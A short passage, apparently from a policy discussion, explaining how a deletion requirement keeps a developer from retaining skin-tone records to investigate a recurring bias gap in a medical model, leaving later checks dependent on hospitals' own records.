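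Under the deletion requirement, a developer that has corrected a model can't keep its skin-tone records to investigate a gap that reappears at another hospital. That hospital can keep skin type in patients' medical records, so later checks will depend on whether its staff recorded it.
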